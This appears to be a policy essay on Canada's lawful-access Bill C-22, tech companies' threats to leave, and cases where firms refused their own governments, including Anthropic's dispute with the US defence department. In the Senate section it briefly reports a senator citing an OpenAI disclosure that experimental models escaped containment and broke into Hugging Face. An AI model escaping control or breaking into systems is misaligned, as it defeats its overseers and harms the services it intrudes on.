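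Part 2 applies to "electronic service providers", which covers almost any organisation that serves people in Canada electronically. Signal's Udbhav Tiwari told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security (2026) that the category in a similar Australian law stretched to fast food chains and shopping mall Wi-Fi. The main duties would fall on "core providers", which the cabinet would name later by regulation. But the minister could impose the same duties on any other provider by order, without publishing the order. A small messaging service therefore can't tell from the bill whether it will have to do anything.

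The government could require a provider to develop, test and maintain the ability to extract information, and to install equipment that gives officials access. Officials would still need legal authority, usually a warrant, to obtain anyone's data.

The government could also make providers keep metadata on all their users, though not the content of messages, web browsing history or social media activity. The House cut the maximum period from a year to six months and limited the requirement to categories of metadata that the cabinet considers essential to investigations. Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association pointed out to the House of Commons committee that police need a court order to make a company keep one customer's metadata for 90 days, while the government needs only a regulation to make it keep every customer's metadata for much longer.

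A provider could not reveal what a ministerial order requires, or even that it had received one. Under the House's amendments, the minister may permit disclosure and must permit it when a regulator, such as the privacy commissioner, needs the information. Each order needs approval from the intelligence commissioner, who must be a retired judge, and no order can last more than two years.

### When a provider can refuse

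A provider does not have to comply if doing so would require it to introduce a systemic vulnerability or prevent it from fixing one. The committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), whose wording the House adopted, defines a systemic vulnerability as a credible risk, based on recognised international technical standards, that someone without authority could access secure information. The definition excludes risks that relate only to people subject to a warrant or similar order.

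The House also added a clause saying that a provider need not decrypt data, or enable officials to decrypt it, unless it supplied the encryption and has what it needs to unlock the data. Signal doesn't have its users' keys, so the government could not order it to decrypt their messages. The clause would apparently also protect Apple from a Canadian order to unlock data encrypted with Advanced Data Protection.

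If the minister orders a messaging service to write an update that copies a suspect's messages before they are encrypted, the decryption clause may not help the service, because nobody has to decrypt anything. The service would have to argue that the update is a systemic vulnerability, and the minister could answer that only people named in warrants are at risk. The bill's definition of "systemic vulnerability" doesn't settle this disagreement, which also arose over Apple in Britain.

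If the provider refuses, the government can order it to comply, and the provider can then ask the minister to review that order. So it could take the provider a long time to find out whether its reading of the exception is right.

The exception may also not cover phones. Diab, a law professor, notes in *Ottawa Reboots Its Lawful Access Bill* that it protects an "electronic service". If Apple refused to alter the iPhone's operating system, the minister could say that the system is part of the equipment, so the exception doesn't apply. Unlike the earlier bill, this one lets companies share information about vulnerabilities they discover, a change Diab welcomes.

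### The case for the bill

Supporters say some providers can't carry out a court order because they have never built the means to do so. One MP told the House that investigations had "stalled and in some cases gone cold" for this reason alone, according to openparliament.ca. Liberal MPs said police chiefs across Canada were united in asking for the law. Officers could once find a suspect's details in the phone book, but now they must work out which of many online services to ask.

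Few people in the debate opposed lawful access legislation altogether. Public Safety Canada (2026) told its minister that all parties supported the principle of a clear, modern regime. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) calls the bill "long-overdue and contentious". Even Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, who wanted Part 2 scrapped, accepted that a version of Part 1 could help the police. The Canadian Bar Association recommended splitting the bill, and Conservative MPs, who were ready to pass Part 1 before the summer, proposed doing so.

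The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the police need Part 2. The Canadian Bar Association said the government had not shown that existing law was inadequate, since judges can already order companies to assist an investigation. Claude DeBellefeuille of the Bloc Québécois, who wanted to give the police better tools, told the committee that only police forces had supported the bill as it stood.

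The government says the companies have misread the bill. It relies on the exception for systemic vulnerabilities, which its May briefing notes cite, according to the anoni.net community's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). Apple's Erik Neuenschwander responded that the bill doesn't put a hole in the wall, but it allows secret orders that do. He also said that the government's intentions "aren't coming through clearly in the language", according to Q107's *Apple, Google say lawful access bill could undermine user safety, privacy*.

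The government's answer on encryption became stronger in June, when the House added the decryption clause. But companies have read the metadata rules correctly. Part 2 would let the government order a service to keep records that it doesn't keep now, and officials later told senators that this was one of the bill's main purposes.

### Who said they would leave

Signal made the most explicit threat to leave. When Tiwari repeated it to MPs on 2 June, a Conservative asked whether only an order for access to messages would make Signal leave. Tiwari said that either a duty to keep metadata or a duty to redesign the system would be enough.

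He wanted Parliament to drop Part 2. Failing that, he asked for four things:

- a court's approval before any order to alter a security system
- an independent assessment of whether each requirement is feasible and safe
- a ban on weakening or bypassing encryption
- a ban on forcing a provider to collect metadata it doesn't already hold

The VPN company NordVPN also said it would rather stop serving Canadians than compromise their security, according to The Logic. Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill* reported that DuckDuckGo, known for a search engine that doesn't track its users, was considering leaving. Windscribe, a Canadian VPN company, said it might move its headquarters, which it could do while still serving Canadians.

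Apple, Google and Meta objected to the bill and asked for amendments. Apple's Neuenschwander said inserting back doors was "something Apple will never do". Meta's witness said nobody could build one for the police without creating a weakness that criminals could use (Reevely, 2026, *Meta joins Apple in opposing Canada’s digital wiretapping bill*). Google wanted the bill to forbid any order requiring a company to change a product (Reevely, 2026, *Keep police out of our tech stack, Google asks MPs*).

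OpenMedia (2026) nevertheless wrote of "Apple and Meta's threat to leave Canada". The Saskatchewan news site paNOW was more careful, reporting that Apple and Meta feared for their encryption while Signal and NordVPN might pull out. A company can refuse to build something without leaving. Apple has made the same promise about back doors in Britain, where it withdrew one feature and went on selling phones. If Canada gave Apple an order it couldn't accept, the company would be more likely to withdraw a feature than to leave.

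### How Parliament voted

The companies had little time to influence the House. MPs had to submit amendments by 1 June, the day before Signal testified. Apple had sent a brief more than a week earlier, but members said it had not reached them. The committee's clerk blamed translation delays for late documents. DeBellefeuille asked Tiwari what would reassure Signal enough to stay and urged him to send wording before the committee began voting on the bill's clauses.

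The government then cut the debate short with a motion passed on 17 June (Song and Graham, 2026, *Bill C-22*). According to Geist (2026), the House approved the bill the next day in a single motion covering several bills, so MPs never voted on it individually at that stage. Liberals dismissed the privacy concerns as "tinfoil hat" fears, Global News reported. In another post, Geist (2026) replied that a government doesn't amend a bill to satisfy people in tinfoil hats.

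The Senate took longer to consider the bill. In October, Senator Yuen Pau Woo argued that the security risks had grown since the House voted, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its experimental models had escaped containment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Bill C-22*, Woo said the government had not yet shown that the benefits to investigators justified building new means of access.

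The Senate's national security committee voted on 19 amendments in late November and adopted 11, according to Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. The government supported eight of them. The other three passed despite the objections of the bill's sponsor, Senator Baltej Dhillon:

- By 10 votes to 2, senators required the cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that every obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate.
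- By 8 votes to 5, they widened the definition of a systemic vulnerability. It no longer depends on international technical standards, and it now covers the risk that someone could alter data as well as read it. The exclusion for people under a warrant remains.
- By 7 votes to 6, they required an annual report on how officials use orders for subscriber information.

The requirement for necessity and proportionality could matter most to a company that wants to stay in Canada, because the company could ask a court to rule that keeping six months of records on every user is disproportionate. The government opposes the requirement, and the House could remove it.

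The Senate committee rejected an amendment from Senator Colin Deacon that would have limited retention to metadata that providers already collect. Officials had said that such a limit would undermine a key goal of the bill. The next day Deacon asked to reopen the question because some colleagues hadn't fully understood his arguments. Two senators who had voted against the amendment supported him, but his motion failed on a 6 to 6 tie.

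In a last attempt to protect encryption, Woo proposed an amendment on 3 December that would have stopped the government from using Part 2 to make a provider decrypt information or "circumvent, remove, or reduce the effectiveness of" any electronic protection. That would have ruled out requiring an update that copies messages before encryption. Dhillon said the amendment would take the country back to the start, but when Woo pressed him, he agreed that it wouldn't affect metadata retention or the new powers in Part 1. The Senate defeated the amendment by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions, and passed the bill by 58 to 6, with three abstentions.

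### What the threats achieved

Most of the changes match something that companies asked for, but they usually got less than they wanted.

| Request | Who asked | What Parliament had done by 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Part 2 | Signal | Kept it |
| Protect encryption explicitly | Signal, Apple, Google | Ruled out forced decryption by providers without the keys, but rejected a ban on circumventing encryption |
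| Widen "systemic vulnerability" | Apple, Google | Changed "substantial" risk to "credible" risk and added the alteration of data |
| Collect no new metadata | Signal | Refused, but halved the maximum retention period |
| Require a judge's approval | Signal, Google | Kept approval by the intelligence commissioner |
| Relax secrecy | Apple, Google | Let the minister permit disclosure |
| Remove ministerial orders | Google | Kept them, with a two-year limit |

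The table doesn't show that the companies caused these changes. Philippe Dufresne, the privacy commissioner, had also asked for a better definition of a systemic vulnerability, permission for companies to talk to regulators, and the requirement for necessity and proportionality. Bar associations and civil liberties groups made similar requests. Dufresne probably influenced the necessity and proportionality requirement more than any company did.

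One way to isolate the effect of threatening to leave is to look at what mattered most to the firms that threatened. All the large companies wanted to protect encryption, and the House gave them part of what they asked for. Metadata was a more fundamental problem for Signal and the VPN providers, because they promise to keep almost none. The government refused to give up the principle of mandatory metadata retention. The shorter retention limit helps a company that already keeps records, but Signal would have to build a system to collect them under either limit.

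The threats did get attention. DeBellefeuille asked Tiwari what would keep Signal in Canada, and Deacon's amendment would have met one of Signal's four requests. The tied vote suggests that the case for the amendment persuaded some senators who had first opposed it. But there is no clear sign that threatening to leave won a concession that objecting alone would not have.

The government may have resisted because it had little to lose if these services left, so one of the conditions for a successful threat was missing. When officials explained to senators why they needed new metadata, they gave the example of signalling between phones and cell towers. That data comes from mobile operators, which can't leave the country. Parliament could have required it from operators and exempted messaging apps, which might have kept Signal in Canada without giving up that goal. But the federal police wanted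 metadata from other providers too. Assistant Commissioner Richard Burchill told senators that metadata passes through every provider's systems, and that it "becomes problematic" if a provider says that collecting it doesn't fit its business model. Geist concluded that such a provider would have to collect the data or leave.

### How to tell whether the companies mean it

The bill can become law if the House accepts the Senate's text or the two chambers agree on another. Signal would not have to leave that day to show it was serious, because its condition for leaving is an order it can't accept. BetaKit reported in October that Signal would shut down in Canada if the bill became law and the government enforced it.

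The first clear test would be a regulation that names messaging services as core providers and lists the metadata they must keep. Signal would then have to refuse publicly, stop serving Canadians or start collecting the records. Signal publishes its responses to court orders, which would help outsiders check whether it had complied. If it answered a Canadian order with six months of contacts instead of the two dates it discloses now, it would have complied and broken its word.

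A ministerial order would be harder to detect, because Signal could not mention it without permission. The public might see only that Signal had stopped working in Canada, or had changed its privacy promises without explaining why. The government could also decide never to enforce the duty against Signal. Signal would then stay without complying, and its threat to leave would remain untested. Tiwari accepted that such a stalemate was possible but thought it very unlikely, given the powers in the bill.

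NordVPN could carry out its threat more simply, by no longer selling subscriptions to Canadians. If it moved its servers out of Canada, as it did in India, but kept its Canadian customers, it would protect them without doing what it threatened. DuckDuckGo was only considering its options, so it would not break a promise by staying.

Apple, Google and Meta promised not to build back doors but didn't say they would leave Canada, so they should be judged on whether they keep that promise. A company ordered to bypass encryption could fight the order, withdraw the affected feature or secretly comply. Canadians would notice if a feature disappeared, but secret compliance could go undiscovered for years.

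## When the demand comes from a company's own government

Most of the companies that warned Canada could leave and keep operating elsewhere. Windscribe, which is Canadian, would have to move its headquarters. A company in that position has its managers, bank accounts and often its engineers within reach of the courts that enforce the order. It can close, move abroad or fight the order, and companies in the United States and Switzerland have tried all of these.

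### Yahoo's secret challenge

In November 2007, the month its executives appeared before Congress over Shi Tao, Yahoo was refusing orders from its own government. The Protect America Act, passed that August, let officials direct a provider to hand over the communications of people they reasonably believed to be outside the United States, without a judge approving the individual targets. Yahoo argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

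The case went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government. In April 2008 it ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed, but the court wouldn't suspend the order in the meantime, and the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. Yahoo's revenue was about $19 million a day, so the daily fine would have overtaken it in the eighth week. By the end of that week Yahoo would have owed a total of about $446 million. Yahoo began to comply in May.

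In August the appeal court ruled against Yahoo. The judges held that the government needed no warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance, and that its procedures for choosing targets and protecting Americans' data made the searches reasonable. The government had not shown Yahoo's lawyers all the classified material it gave the judges. In 2009 the court published a censored opinion that left out Yahoo's name, and most of the documents came out only in 2014.

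Yahoo lost, but it made the government defend the law against an opponent. It seems to have been less willing to fight the next time. In October 2016 journalists reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence agencies, and that its head of security had resigned over it. Executives had reportedly decided not to contest the demand partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading.

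### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 accounts, and Ladar Levison ran it almost alone. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for the metadata of one customer, Edward Snowden. When Levison resisted, the government demanded the private keys that protected every customer's connection to the service. He offered to write software that would record only Snowden's metadata, but prosecutors didn't want to depend on him to collect it.

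A judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys. He printed them on 11 pages in type so small it was almost impossible to read. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so two days later, and on 8 August he closed the service. He wrote that the alternative was to become "complicit in crimes against the American people", and that the law stopped him from explaining why.

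Closing Lavabit stopped the FBI from using the keys to watch its customers in future. But the agency already had the keys and might have been able to decrypt any earlier traffic that someone had recorded. Customers also lost their email without warning. Silent Circle, another American company, closed its encrypted email service the next day, before receiving any order. That let it delete its customers' messages lawfully, which a company generally can't do once it has been ordered to produce them.

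An appeal court upheld the penalty against Levison in April 2014. It did not decide whether the government may demand keys that expose every customer, because he had not properly raised that objection in the lower court, where he had at first appeared without a lawyer.

### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple gave investigators the data it held, including old iCloud backups. In February 2016 a magistrate ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software that would remove the limit and let the FBI enter guesses by computer.

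Without the limit on guesses, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, because the phone needs only about 80 milliseconds to check each one. Apple argued that once it had written software to remove the limit, it would have to use it again and again. The government answered that the software could work on this phone alone and never leave Apple's premises. But the Manhattan district attorney said that he also had about 175 locked iPhones, so Apple had good reason to expect more orders.

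The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed for their work. Apple publicly refused to comply and asked the court to cancel the order. The day before the March hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because an outside company had opened the phone. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not pursued every option before going to court, and that one FBI official was frustrated when the outside solution ended the case against Apple.

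Apple kept its software unchanged in the San Bernardino case, but it didn't win a ruling. A magistrate in Brooklyn had rejected a similar request in a drug case in February 2016, but his decision didn't bind other courts. The San Bernardino case suggests that refusal can push investigators towards hacking one phone, but it is weaker evidence that American law protects a company that refuses.

### Proton's servers

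In 2021 Proton won a Swiss court ruling that email services like its own were not telecommunications providers and so did not have the same duty to retain data. Early in 2025 the Swiss government proposed changing its surveillance ordinance, which ministers can do without a new act of parliament. The change would have required many more online services to identify their users, keep metadata, and remove any encryption they had applied themselves, though not end-to-end encryption between users.

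Proton said that it would leave Switzerland rather than comply. In July 2025 it launched its AI chatbot on servers outside the country and said that most of its other physical infrastructure would follow (Swissinfo, *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers*, 2025). The government paused the proposal, but in June 2026 it was still planning to extend the ordinance, according to Bilanz's *Datenschutz* (2026), a commentary that called the likely damage irreparable. The dispute between the police and the privacy industry was still unresolved that September (Zhang, *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*, 2026).

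Moving the servers makes Proton's threat to leave more believable, since most of the expensive work of leaving is under way. But the move protects users less than it seems to, because Proton is still a Swiss company and a Swiss court can order its managers to produce data wherever the servers are. German police can also get access to servers in Germany. To escape the ordinance, Proton would have to move the company itself and find a country whose government won't propose something similar.

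Switzerland has also protected Proton from foreign police. Swiss law generally makes it a crime for a company to hand customer data directly to a foreign prosecutor, so requests had to go through Swiss authorities. In 2021 those authorities approved a foreign request, and Proton had to record a French climate activist's IP address. According to *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben* (Steiger, 2026), Proton and other Swiss companies have been able since October 2026 to apply for a permit to answer EU law enforcement directly. A company that takes the permit can no longer refuse those requests by saying that Swiss law forbids it to answer them.

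### Anthropic and the US defence department

The American government wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without the company's limits on surveillance. It did not ask for Anthropic's user data or for access to its customers' accounts.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the department to use Claude for tasks such as offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

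That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop them too. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them.

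In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused his own government's demand. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and argued that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

Suppose an analyst needs an hour to build such a picture of one person. Covering 330 million people would take 165,000 analysts a full year, which no agency could afford. A model that does the same work in seconds would remove this limit without any change in the law. If the records show a nurse's phone and a journalist's phone in the same café every Tuesday, the model could identify the nurse as a possible source without anyone asking a phone company for data.

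Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department called the restrictions unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered these uses. That reply doesn't address data that agencies can buy legally. The department's better argument was about who decides. An official complained that Anthropic had expected the department to ask the company for permission whenever it needed an exception, and a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval. Anthropic said that it had never tried to limit particular military operations.

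On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He then issued formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but later conceded that Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has installed it. A day after the formal designation, the official who had called Anthropic a "hostile" party emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors,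 but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in the case about the second law. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law concerned suppliers who might commit sabotage or steal data, and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

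On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. As of 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its work. The government has also appealed against an injunction that Lin issued in March.

People who believe that companies should obey the law have little reason to condemn the refusal itself. Anthropic broke no law by declining to sell on certain terms, and it offered to help the department switch suppliers. Thayer (2026), who supports the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses after the armed forces have come to depend on its product.

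The refusal probably hasn't protected many Americans from surveillance. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised these concerns, and by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, Constantin reports. Even if the department had accepted the restrictions, they would have been hard to enforce, since Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude to do. A contract would still have given an official inside the department grounds to object. The refusal also made the little-known practice of buying Americans' data part of a national argument.

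### The charge of double standards

American companies that resist foreign governments hand over foreigners' data to the US government. In July 2008 Congress replaced the law Yahoo had challenged with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has let officials direct American providers to supply the communications of foreigners abroad. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 268,590 targets in 2023. A journalist in São Paulo can be one of them even if he is not suspected of a crime, because the test is whether surveillance of him would yield foreign intelligence. Like the foreigners affected by the British notice to Apple, he has no vote on the law. American courts also give him little constitutional protection.

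Critics can fairly ask why Apple and Google challenge British and Canadian powers in court or in parliament but supply data under this one. Anthropic is open to a similar criticism. Its restriction covers the surveillance of Americans and does not protect the journalist, and Amodei wrote that the company supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

One reply is that a court oversees American surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling their data, usually once a year, but it does not approve each target. British warrants get closer scrutiny, since a judicial commissioner has to approve each one. The American court does find abuses, and an opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches of the data, many of them about Americans. But the court found them afterward, and a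 foreigner whose messages officials read would normally never know.

Europe's highest court tested this reply in 2020, when it struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because American law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary and gave them no effective remedy. The United States then tightened its rules and created a new review court, and in September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to the replacement agreement. The safeguards are therefore better than when Yahoo fought the government's demands, largely because of the European ruling.

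Companies also say that American orders are narrower. An order under Section 702 must specify an account, phone number or similar identifier, so it is far narrower than a retention mandate covering everyone in Canada, but no narrower than a British warrant for one customer's iCloud data. The programme's total reach is also large. If each target in 2023 wrote to 40 other people, with no overlap, it would have picked up messages from more than ten million people who were not targets.

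The most convincing reply is that American law has not made companies weaken their encryption. The 1994 interception law excludes messaging services, and Apple avoided having to write new software in 2016. In 2018 the government tried to make Facebook tap encrypted Messenger voice calls, but a judge reportedly refused to hold the company in contempt. A company treats its own government and a foreign one consistently if it gives both the data it holds and refuses to build new access for either.

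The main counterexample is Lavabit, which an American court forced to hand over keys that exposed all its customers. Outsiders can't rule out other cases, because Section 702 obliges providers to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", the orders are secret, and the ruling on Facebook is sealed. A company could answer the charge better by saying publicly that it would also refuse to weaken its product for Washington, and by collecting less data about everyone.

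That would still not protect the foreigners whose data the company holds. Apple, for example, could turn on its strongest cloud encryption by default for all customers, which would put their backups and photos out of reach of both American and British orders. It has chosen not to, partly because customers who lose their keys would lose their data. As long as most accounts stay readable, complaints about foreign governments' demands will look selective to people outside the United States.

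### What refusal without exit requires of courts

A company that stays and refuses depends on a judge to suspend the penalties while the case goes on. Yahoo had to start handing over data three months before the appeal court ruled. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within a month, but the court in Washington refused to suspend them in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the management of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the department will probably have replaced Claude by then.

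The judge also needs to hear from an opponent who can check the government's claims. Lin could compare the government's warnings with the government's own emails. Yahoo's lawyers had to argue against documents they couldn't read. Since 2015, American law has let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. These lawyers help, but they don't know a company's systems as well as its engineers do. As Levison found, a small company's case may depend on hiring its own lawyer early.

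Publicity helped Apple and Anthropic because they could explain their refusals to customers and attract supporters. Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI filed a brief on its side. Yahoo fought alone because its case was secret. American courts have mostly accepted this secrecy. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures on the national security orders it received, and lost its appeal in 2023.

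Finally, courts have to stop a government from punishing a refusal that the law allows. Anthropic estimated in its filings that the measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the contract was worth. Its petition argues that the September ruling leaves other American companies open to the same treatment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier that has seen this may accept "all lawful uses" without asking what they include, and the public would then never hear of a dispute.
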